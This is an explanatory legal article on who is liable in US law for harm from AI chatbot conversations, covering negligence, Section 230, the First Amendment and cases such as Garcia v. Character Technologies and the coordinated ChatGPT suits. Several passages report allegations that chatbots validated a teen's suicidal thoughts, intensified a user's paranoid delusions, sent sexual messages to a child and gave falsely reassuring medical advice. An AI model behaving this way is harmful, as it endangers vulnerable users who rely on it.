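# Who Is Legally Responsible for Harm from AI Conversations: Tort and Secondary Liability

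## What must be shown before a company pays for harm from a chatbot conversation?

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Another, Character Technologies' Character.AI, lets users talk with invented or imitated personalities. Since 2024, a growing number of people in the United States have sued chatbot companies, blaming these conversations for injuries and deaths. Most of the suits rest on tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim damages. American tort law is mostly state law that judges have developed case by case.

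A chatbot conversation may involve both a developer, which trains the model, and a deployer, which offers it to users in an application. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. A language model composes a reply one fragment of text at a time. At each step, it computes how probable every possible next fragment is, given the conversation so far, and picks one. The developer shapes those probabilities in training and the deployer steers them with instructions and filters, but nobody at either company chooses the words of a given reply. Older cases about harmful words usually involved a person who had written or spoken them. Because no person writes or speaks a chatbot's reply, much of the litigation concerns what should take that person's place.

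### Who gets hurt, and how

In many of the suits, the user was the person harmed. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice and that he put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to the legal news service Law360 (*Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

In other cases, the user hurts someone else. The heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued after her son killed her and then himself, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his delusions (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*). The largest group of such suits concerns a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. After a first round in April, plaintiffs filed thirty complaints on a single day in September 2026 (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

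In other cases, the model's statement causes the harm directly. The model writes something false about a real person, other people read it, and the person sues for defamation, the tort of injuring a reputation with a false statement. *Tracker of tort lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025), from the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, listed six such American suits in November 2025, three against Google and one each against Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

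The person suing (the plaintiff) faces different difficulties in these situations. When the user is hurt, the company can point to the user's own choices. When the user attacks a stranger, the victim may never have used the chatbot, and the user directly caused the injury. A defamed person doesn't face these problems, but it may be unclear who, if anyone, made the statement.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

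The ordinary tort claim is negligence. To win, a plaintiff has to prove all four of these things, each as more likely than not: that the company owed the injured person a duty of care, that it breached the duty by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach caused the harm, and that there was real damage.

The chatbot companies contest nearly all of this. OpenAI disputes duty in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which it has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Breach depends on what the company did or failed to do, and most of the evidence for that is in the company's own files. Plaintiffs in California allege, for instance, that OpenAI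 released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing.

Causation may be the hardest of the four to prove in the suicide cases. The plaintiff must show both that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is close enough for the law to count. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at sixteen, allege that ChatGPT validated his self-destructive thoughts and drew him away from his family. OpenAI responds that he had earlier problems and that ChatGPT pointed him to crisis lines and trusted people more than a hundred times. Calvert (2026), a legal scholar who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, sets out both sides in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. He expects causation to be disputed in court case by case, because many factors influence a suicide.

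Damage is seldom in dispute when someone has died, but it is more of an issue when the chatbot's user survived. Several of the people whom Tech Justice Law Project, a legal advocacy group, represents against OpenAI say they were involuntarily committed, had their professional reputations ruined or went into debt after delusions that they blame on the chatbot.

Strict liability removes breach from the four elements, so the plaintiff need not prove that the company was careless but must still prove causation and damage. The plaintiff must instead prove something about the thing sold. In Florida, for example, the plaintiff must prove that a product was defective. This is why plaintiffs want chatbots to count as products and why companies work so hard to resist that label.

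All of this describes direct liability, where a company pays for its own wrong. Secondary liability is for contributing to someone else's wrong, and its main form in these cases is aiding and abetting. The plaintiff must show that another party committed a wrong, that the defendant actually knew of it, and that the defendant gave substantial help. Carelessly failing to find out is not enough. The family of someone killed by a user can therefore claim, based on the same conversation, both that the company was careless in building or running the chatbot and that it knowingly helped the killer, and a jury could accept the first claim but reject the second.

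### Product, speech or platform content

Before a court considers the elements of a claim, it often has to decide which of three ways to classify the chatbot's output. The classification affects which claims can go forward.

| Label | What it allows | What it blocks | Who argues for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Strict liability for a defective design or a missing warning | The simple answer that the company was careful | Injured users and their families |
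| Speech | A defence under the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech | Most tort claims, unless the words fall in an unprotected category such as incitement to violence | Character Technologies; scholars such as Calvert |
| Platform content | Immunity under Section 230, a 1996 federal statute | Claims that treat the company as publisher or speaker of information someone else supplied | Companies that liken a chatbot to a website hosting other people's posts |

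OpenAI prefers a fourth word, "service". A service provider can still be negligent, but strict product liability does not apply to it.

The labels can overlap within a single app, such as Character.AI. Its maker decided whether to check users' ages and how human its characters should seem, and those decisions look like product design. The characters' sentences look like speech. Users can also create their own characters by entering a name, a description and a definition, and that material comes from someone other than the company. A court may therefore sort the claims in one lawsuit under different headings, as the judge in the best-known case began to do.

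### Garcia v. Character Technologies

That case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy who started using Character.AI in April 2023, at fourteen. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. Her lawyers call it the country's first wrongful death suit against an AI company. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee about her son and attached the order in which federal judge Anne Conway summarised her allegations.

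According to those allegations, Sewell came to depend on the app within a couple of months, especially on a character based on a figure from *Game of Thrones* that said it loved him. He withdrew from friends and sport, and his schoolwork suffered. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with the character, and died by suicide.

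Garcia objected to what the characters wrote, including sexual messages to a child. She also objected to the app's design, because it did not verify ages, gave users no way to report problems or filter out indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Until August 2024, the app was rated for ages twelve and up.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, which made the app, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had worked on a conversational model at Google. Garcia alleged that Google refused to release that model in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that the two men left to build their own. Google later supplied the startup with cloud computing, and in August 2024 it licensed the startup's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion and rehired both founders. Garcia argued that Google was liable for its own wrong, as the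 maker of a component in a defective product, and for aiding and abetting Character Technologies. Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app and had only invested in the startup and sold it services.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Conway mostly denied the defendants' request to dismiss the case. She allowed the claims for negligence, product liability, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices to proceed, along with the claims against Google, but dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She treated the app as a product where the claims arose from its design, and she declined at that stage to hold that its output is speech. The founders argued that a Florida court lacked jurisdiction over them, and she allowed them to raise the point again after Garcia had gathered evidence on it.

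No trial followed. Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* records that court filings on January 7, 2026 showed Google and Character Technologies had agreed to settle suits over several underage users, two of whom had died by suicide. In mid-February, Calvert was still writing that settlements, including Garcia's, "may soon arrive", and described a joint statement in which the company and the plaintiffs' law firm praised the company's new safety measures for teenagers. A settlement is a contract that ends the case without a finding that the company did wrong, before a jury or an appeal court can rule on it.

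### What a ruling at this stage decides

A motion to dismiss, which California state courts call a demurrer, is a request to end a case because the complaint, even if true, states no valid claim. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and asks whether they make a plausible case. The judge does not assume that bare legal conclusions are true. Judge Conway, for instance, wrote only that the allegations, "if true", could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective.

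When a plaintiff survives the motion to dismiss, it is therefore still undecided whether the design caused the death, whether a warning would have changed anything, and what the company's engineers knew. The defendants can also raise their legal defences again on fuller evidence. But the plaintiff can now demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which gives the company a stronger reason to settle.

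Such a ruling also doesn't bind anyone outside the case. American courts must follow the courts above them, and no court is below a trial court. Other judges may adopt or ignore Judge Conway's reasoning, just as she was free to reject the other trial courts' decisions she drew on. She was also a federal judge applying Florida tort law, on which the Florida Supreme Court has final authority. Trial judges do reach opposite results, as in 2023, when a state court and a federal court in California disagreed on whether claims about a social media platform could proceed as product claims.

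### The cases now pending

With *Garcia* ending, the largest group of suits by users and their families is in California. In November 2025 Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which had also brought Garcia's case, filed seven suits there against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The lawyers then asked for a single judge to handle those seven and the Raine family's earlier suit. They warned that separate judges might rule inconsistently and noted that appeal courts had said almost nothing on the subject. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raine family opposed it.

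In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (February 3, 2026), Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition to coordinate the cases, which by then numbered twelve: five from Los Angeles, five from San Francisco and one each from San Diego and Alameda. They became Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 (JCCP 5431), *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The cases share a judge and the preparation for trial, but unlike in a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate claim and must still prove an individual injury. Judge Murphy halted all challenges to the complaints until a trial judge took over.

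The judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a joint leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported about two dozen suits at the time of a July hearing, when the plaintiffs' lawyers expected fifty or more. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the count at 33 on December 1. The increase is poor evidence of how often chatbots cause harm, because it measures how many people have sued and lawyers now advertise for such clients.

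Judge Schulman's rulings will govern only the coordinated cases. But Judge Murphy also named the Court of Appeal in San Francisco to review them, and a published opinion from that court would bind trial courts throughout California. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal suit about a man who killed his mother and himself, partly because the harms it alleges differ from those in the state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

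States are also suing. Some had already sued Character Technologies by February 2026, as Calvert noted, and Florida sued OpenAI in June. On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

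Unlike a bereaved family, a state that sues over deception can usually win penalties or an order to change the practice without proving that a particular conversation caused a particular death. The dispute over causation that dominates the Raine case may therefore matter much less in state suits. Even if a state won, the families would still have to prove most of their own case.

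## Does Section 230 protect a company for what its model writes?

A company that qualifies for Section 230 wins even if its carelessness caused harm. That makes the 1996 statute the most valuable defence a chatbot company could have. But it fits chatbots awkwardly, because Congress wrote it for services that carry other people's words.

Congress passed Section 230 in response to court decisions that made online services liable for offensive posts they missed if they had voluntarily removed others. Those decisions gave services a reason to remove nothing. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen recounts this history in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. Section 230's operative sentence forbids courts to treat a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of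 any information provided by another information content provider".

A defendant must satisfy every part of that sentence. It must run an interactive computer service, which covers almost any website or app that many people use at once, chatbots included. The claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker. A defamation claim plainly does, and so does any claim that the company should have monitored or removed what others posted. Finally, the information must come from someone else, and most of the argument over chatbots is about this requirement.

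### Creating content "in part"

Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A company that wrote half of a harmful statement is therefore not protected for that statement, and neither is whoever wrote the rest. Read loosely, though, the definition would leave almost nobody protected, since a website that formats and sorts a post has in some sense helped to develop it. Courts have narrowed the definition with the material-contribution test.

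The Ninth Circuit set the test in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). A website loses Section 230 protection when it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct". The court's example was an editor who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork. Roommates.com matched people looking for shared housing. It required users to answer questions about sex, sexual orientation and children, and it filtered listings by the answers, which housing groups called illegal discrimination. The court held that the company had helped to develop the answers it required, so Section 230 did not cover them, though it did cover whatever users chose to type in a blank comments box. The company still won the case in 2012, when the same court held that housing discrimination law does not apply to the choice of a roommate.

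The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, clarified the test in *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014). A gossip site had published anonymous users' sexual accusations about a schoolteacher. Its owner chose which submissions to post and added his own remarks. A jury awarded the teacher $338,000, but the appeals court overturned the award. It held that selecting the posts, and even approving of them, was not a material contribution, which it defined as "being responsible for what makes the displayed content allegedly unlawful".

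### A quotation, a summary and a piece of advice

Suppose a user asks about a local builder, and the chatbot copies a sentence word for word from a review site. The reviewer wrote the sentence, including anything false in it. The company only selected and displayed it, so under *Jones* Section 230 should protect the company much as it protects a search engine. This holds only if the quotation is genuine. If the model changes a word or attaches the sentence to a different builder, the reviewer did not supply the resulting error.

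Now suppose the chatbot reads ten pages about the builder and writes a paragraph. Condensing other people's text is ordinary editorial work, and under the statute's definitions a protected service can be one whose software is able to "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit protected Google over a search result whose excerpt ran together the entries for two unrelated court cases, making the plaintiff appear connected with a child-abuse prosecution. But Google had only trimmed text that someone else had written, whereas a model writes new sentences. If one page wrongly reports that the builder was convicted of fraud, and the summary repeats this faithfully, the falsehood came from the page. If the pages describe two builders with the same name, and the summary attributes one builder's conviction to the other, the model introduced the falsehood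 when it combined the pages.

One recent ruling suggests how a court might treat the second kind of error. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a suit against LiveRamp, which sells dossiers on individuals. The judge held that LiveRamp was itself a content provider, responsible at least in part for creating the dossiers. Goldman, a law professor, objects to the judge's looser remark that a company loses protection whenever it "shapes" content. A chatbot company would object too, since every summary shapes its sources. Google places such summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results, and a Munich court has ruled on them under German law.

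Finally, suppose the user describes chest pain and the chatbot composes a reassuring answer, much as the Florida pastor alleges ChatGPT did. The user supplied the symptoms, but the model composed the reassurance that makes the answer harmful, so the company has little to attribute to anyone else. Most of the suicide and violence suits concern replies of this kind. The company's Section 230 defence gets stronger the more the user dictates. If a user tells a chatbot to write that a neighbour is a thief, and it returns the same accusation in neater prose, the user is the source of the libel and the company looks more like the maker of a word processor.

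### The arguments for and against protection

The argument for protection is that a model's reply derives from text that other people wrote and a prompt that the user wrote, and no employee chooses the words. The lawyer Jess Miers made this case in a 2023 Techdirt essay, comparing ChatGPT with search and autocomplete tools. The argument also draws on *Roommates.com*, where the judges said that offering "neutral tools" that users put to unlawful use does not count as developing content. On this view, a general-purpose model is a neutral tool because it handles requests for recipes and requests for libels in the same way. Reason, a libertarian magazine, adds that even if a chatbot creates its own content, the developer who trained it and set its limits may not be responsible for that content.

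Former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute, disagrees. Reason quotes him as saying in 2023 that when someone challenges content ChatGPT created, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point that year at the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, saying that AI-written poetry and polemics go beyond picking or digesting content and fall outside the protection. Neither statement binds a court, and the Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez* without interpreting Section 230. Baughman (2026) also argues in *Defamation by chatbot* that the statute does not cover the new technology. Baughman's law firm represents Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist suing Google over its chatbot's statements.

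For newly composed replies, the case against protection is stronger. The plaintiff complains about a particular sentence, which in most cases appears in no training document. The model learned from other people's writing, but that doesn't mean they wrote its reply, just as earlier novelists didn't write a new book because its author had read them. The "neutral tools" argument works when the user supplies the illegal content, as with the dictated libel, but it has little force for harmful content that the user did not ask for. Reason's doubt is hard to reconcile with the statute's definition of a content provider, which covers a "person or entity". A model is not obviously either, so if the company did not provide the reply, it is hard to name anyone else who did.

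Federal trial judges in northern California have addressed related questions in cases about other uses of generative AI. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, one judge held in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) that a site keeps its protection when it uses AI to moderate posts. Other cases concern Meta, which gives advertisers AI tools for improving or rewriting their advertisements. In *Forrest* (2024) and *Bouck* (2026), the plaintiffs alleged that Meta had materially contributed to fraudulent advertisements, and Section 230 did not end either case at the outset. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged only that fraudsters had used Meta's distribution tools, and the judge dismissed the complaint but let them amend it, according to the law firm Finnegan. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter think *Bouck* could make a platform the "creator" of a false advertisement simply because it supplied the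 AI tool that generated it, but they caution that the judge was assuming the allegations were true.

### Whether chatbot companies have used the defence

Character Technologies had not raised Section 230 in the *Garcia* case by October 2025, according to an interviewee in Fortune (2025), who took this as a sign that companies doubt the defence. A simpler explanation may be that the company was arguing that its characters' output is speech that users have a constitutional right to receive, which is awkward to combine with a claim that someone else supplied that speech.

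OpenAI argued in its answer to the Raine family that Section 230 bars their claims, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a reposted news report. Law360's report on the Florida State University suit mentions only OpenAI's arguments about knowledge and duty. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court relied on ordinary defamation precedents in refusing to dismiss Starbuck's suit, Claims Journal (2026) reported. A direct ruling on Section 230 is most likely to come from the coordinated California cases, which include the Raine suit.

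### Design claims and *Lemmon v. Snap*

Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over something other than content. The leading case is *Lemmon v. Snap* (Ninth Circuit, 2021). Snapchat had a filter that displayed the user's speed on a photo or video. Three young men died in a car crash after one of them used it while the car was travelling at more than 100 miles an hour. Their parents alleged that the filter, together with the app's system of rewards, encouraged dangerous driving. The court let the claim proceed because Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product was independent of its role as a publisher, and because Snap itself had made the filter.

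Few later cases are as clear-cut. The social media features that plaintiffs attack exist to deliver other people's posts, so companies argue that the claims are really about content. That was the main dispute in *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, the first social media addiction suit in the United States to reach a jury.

### *K.G.M. v. Meta*

The plaintiff, whom the court identified by her initials, was twenty at trial. She said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had contributed to her anxiety and depression. She sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap for negligence and failure to warn. Snap and TikTok settled before trial for undisclosed sums.

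Meta argued that features such as infinite scroll, which loads new posts as the user scrolls, had merely led K.G.M. to content, and that Section 230 protected it from liability for that content. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) rejected this argument on November 5, 2025, as she had rejected a version of it in 2023, and refused to give judgment to Meta, Google or TikTok's owner, ByteDance, without a trial. She reasoned that a feature that drives someone to keep consuming harmful content can itself cause harm, and that Section 230 does not apply merely because the injury would not have happened without other people's posts. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her, so a jury would have to decide whether the design or the content was the cause. In July 2024, however, Judge Kuhl had ruled that Section 230 barred liability based on some platform features.

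The jurors heard that they could hold the companies liable only for harm from a feature or activity that was part of the platforms' "design or operation", according to AEI, the think tank for which Calvert writes. On March 25, 2026, after five weeks, they found both companies negligent in designing their platforms and in failing to warn users, and awarded $3 million in compensation. They also found that the companies had acted with malice, according to KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026), and added $3 million in punitive damages. Of the $6 million total, Meta's share was 70 per cent, or $4.2 million, and Google's was 30 per cent, or $1.8 million, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Asks California Judge to Throw out Landmark Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

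Both companies asked Judge Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. At the June hearing, Meta argued that K.G.M. had been addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Judge Kuhl refused both requests on June 9. She noted that the jury had repeatedly been told to disregard content, and she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). She also upheld the punitive award, finding that Meta had shown "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of minors (Social Media Victims Law Center, *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict*, 2026). Meta and Google filed notices of appeal in July (ABC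 News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

The appeal will test the distinction between harm from the scrolling and harm from what was on the screen, which are hard to separate because people don't scroll compulsively through an empty feed. AEI's commentary accuses the plaintiff's lawyers of dodging Section 230 by treating the platforms as defective goods. Judges have also drawn the line between design and publishing in different places. Massachusetts's highest court let that state's design claims against Meta go ahead in April 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* (2026). Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in charge of thousands of similar suits, let most claims proceed but held that many of the features at issue were part of publishing, and called Section 230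 "a fairly significant limitation" on the plaintiffs.

Chatbot plaintiffs may have less need to distinguish a product's design from its content, because Section 230 does not protect a company for words its own model supplied. A missing age check on Character.AI looks like the speed filter in *Lemmon*, because it is a flaw whatever the characters write. An excessively agreeable manner is harder to separate from the words. The distinction matters more where a user wrote the character's definition or where a company claims First Amendment protection for the output.

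### Recommendations as the company's own speech

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, gave a different reason for not applying Section 230. TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of a dangerous challenge to Nylah Anderson, aged ten, who died attempting it. A trial judge dismissed her mother's suit under Section 230 because another user had made the video, but the Third Circuit revived it. Shortly before, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court had reasoned that a platform can be expressing itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. The Third Circuit concluded that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so the information did not come only from "another". The judges noted that the result might differ if Nylah had searched for the video herself.

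By contrast, two other appeals courts, the Second Circuit in 2019 and the Fourth Circuit in 2025, held that Facebook kept its protection when its algorithms recommended users' posts. If *Anderson* is right, a chatbot company has a weaker claim to protection than TikTok, because its model writes the material as well as selecting it. Even a verbatim quotation could lose protection if the chatbot offered it unprompted.

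### Can a company appeal before trial?

In *California v. Meta*, decided on August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit considered whether Section 230 protects a company from trial or only from a judgment against it. Meta and TikTok had appealed immediately when Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss all the claims against them. Federal litigants normally get one appeal, after the case is over. They can appeal earlier if a ruling conclusively settles a question separate from the merits and an appeal court could not effectively review it later. A ruling that denies immunity from suit can meet this test, because a defendant who has already gone through a trial has lost that immunity.

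Judge Nguyen held for a unanimous panel that Section 230 provides a defence to liability, not immunity from suit. An appeal court can still uphold that defence after judgment, so the exception did not apply. She noted that Congress has explicitly granted immunity from suit in other statutes, and that the Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion about Section 230 in 2016. Some earlier Ninth Circuit opinions had called Section 230 an immunity from suit, but she dismissed this as loose wording in cases where nobody had raised the question.

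Mike Masnick objects, in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), that the main benefit of Section 230 is getting weak cases thrown out early. He quotes the warning in *Roommates.com* that websites could otherwise face "death by ten thousand duck-bites", and he counts more than 3,000 suits that can now go forward. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that Meta can afford years of litigation but small services can't, and that small services will protect themselves by taking down users' speech.

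The cost they describe is real, but the ruling is narrower than Masnick's headline suggests. Trial judges can still dismiss a case under Section 230 at the start, and a defendant who loses a motion to dismiss can ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early. Meta asked at one stage, and the judge refused. The worry about users' speech is also weaker for chatbots, because the disputed words are mostly the model's. The ruling does make the motion to dismiss more important for OpenAI in Judge Seeborg's federal case, because losing it would now probably mean handing over internal documents before any appeal. The coordinated cases in California's state courts follow that state's own rules on appeals.

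### Bills in Congress

In 2023, Senator Josh Hawley proposed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from the statute, but it lapsed with that Congress. More recent bills would end Section 230 for everyone. The US Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which Lindsey Graham introduced with nine co-sponsors from both parties, would repeal it two years after enactment. Representative Harriet Hageman's bill would end it after December 31, 2026, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 6746*. Hageman says she wants to force Congress to write a replacement. At a Senate hearing, Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute proposed keeping the protection but making it conditional on privacy, transparency and interoperability rules, as Riverfront Times' *Section 230 Reform Centers AI, Censorship, Children's Safety* reported. If courts conclude that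 Section 230 never covered replies a chatbot composes, repeal would matter more to social media companies than to chatbot companies.

Other bills would create new ways to hold AI companies responsible. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Hawley and Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products, which would allow product liability claims against their makers, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* from Hawley's office. In October 2026, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill meant to make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

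Hawley's GUARD Act has advanced further, passing the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously on April 30, 2026. It would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves or others, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, so prosecutors could enforce those penalties even if Congress left Section 230 unchanged. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

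## Is a model's output protected speech?

Section 230 helps a company only when someone else supplied the harmful words. The First Amendment could protect words that the company's own model composed, and no legislature can write an exception to it. The amendment restrains government, but it also applies to private lawsuits, because the Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that a court uses government power when it awards damages under state law for what someone said. A defendant can therefore raise it as a defense to a tort claim. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that the amendment barred every claim the mother had brought.

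Even where the defence applies, courts give little or no protection to a few categories of speech, such as incitement, obscenity and defamation. Outside those categories, a rule that burdens speech because of its content normally has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must have a compelling reason for the rule and must restrict no more speech than it needs to. A loose standard such as "reasonable care", which each jury applies afresh, has trouble passing that test.

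### Who is speaking?

One argument for protecting a model's output is that the company is the speaker. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, points out that AI firms choose the training data, set the model's goals and decide which requests it will refuse. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE 2025), a free-speech group, compares this to *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court let the organisers of a Boston parade decide who could march. If a state ordered every chatbot to praise the governor, a company that had trained its model to stay neutral would be in the same position as the *Miami Herald*, which in 1974 defeated a Florida law that forced newspapers to print politicians' replies to criticism.

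The theory fits less well when the model writes something its developer tried to prevent. If ChatGPT did reassure the Florida pastor about his symptoms, nobody at OpenAI chose to tell him that, and it is hard to call the advice OpenAI's message. A company that claims the words as its own may also have to answer for them. Goldman, the law professor, suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that this may be why Character Technologies relied on its users' rights. Because it did not claim to be the publisher, it could still deny being one in other cases, such as defamation suits.

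A second theory relies on those users' rights, regardless of who the speaker is. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people confirm that they wanted foreign political propaganda before the post office would deliver it. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, not the foreign senders'. An advocate quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gives the example of a law under which chatbots could recognise only two genders. Such a law would restrict what users can learn, even if a chatbot has no rights and its maker has no opinion.

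The argument that users have a right to receive a model's output is weaker when the user is the person who was hurt. Goldman admits to being "extremely uncomfortable" with celebrating a right to receive messages when the recipient was allegedly addicted to them and used them for self-harm. The right covers information and ideas, so a court may still have to decide whether a model's reply is either.

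Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue in the *Stanford Law Review* (2025) that a model's output is not protected speech because nobody is speaking. Under their principle of "speech certainty", words count as a person's speech only if that person knows what they are saying when they say it. Suppose employees write a message about crisis lines and an app displays it word for word whenever a user mentions suicide. The company knows those words, so they are its speech. If the model composes its own reply instead, the company learns the words no sooner than the user does, so on this view the First Amendment does not cover them.

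Others reach the same conclusion by focusing on intent. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, told the *Garcia* court that model output lacks human intent and expressive purpose because a statistical process generates it. Garcia's lawyers cited a 1983 appeal ruling about Blackie, a talking cat whose owners objected to paying for a business licence. The court in that case doubted that a cat had free-speech rights, and Garcia's lawyers argued that the same problem applies to a chatbot without a human speaker, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

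Speech certainty draws a clear line, but it has some odd results. If an artist built an installation that displayed randomly assembled sentences, none of which the artist knew in advance, few people would accept that a city could switch it off because officials disliked one sentence. FIRE also warns that a government free to regulate the making of speech could block it at the source. A user who asks a chatbot to draft a leaflet and then hands it out is speaking, but on Austin and Levy's view a state might be able to stop the chatbot from drafting it. The users' theory addresses that danger better than the other two theories, since it protects the person who wants the words without claiming that an engineer meant them.

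### *Moody* and the *Garcia* order

The closest Supreme Court decision is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own standards to decide what appears in its main feed. In a footnote, it said it was not addressing feeds that respond only to how users behave online. Florida's law is still in litigation. Masnick's Techdirt post on *Moody* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused both sides' requests to decide the case without a trial.

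Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the majority but wrote separately about automation. She reasoned that if people decide to exclude hateful posts and use an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out a human choice. If they instead let an AI tool judge what is hateful, the link to a human choice might be too weak for the First Amendment to protect the result.

Judge Conway relied on this passage in May 2025. She first accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, although defendants usually assert only their own rights. She then asked whether the characters' messages were speech. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), the company had compared its characters to computer-controlled characters in video games and to people on social media, both of which courts have protected. She replied that similarity alone was not enough and that the company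 had to show *how* its characters resembled those things. The law firm Davis+Gilbert reports that she was not convinced that chatbots communicate in a way comparable to humans speaking through a game's characters.

She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". She left the question open for a fuller record, and the case settled before she returned to it. Courthouse News overstated the ruling when it reported that she had held that language models are not speech.

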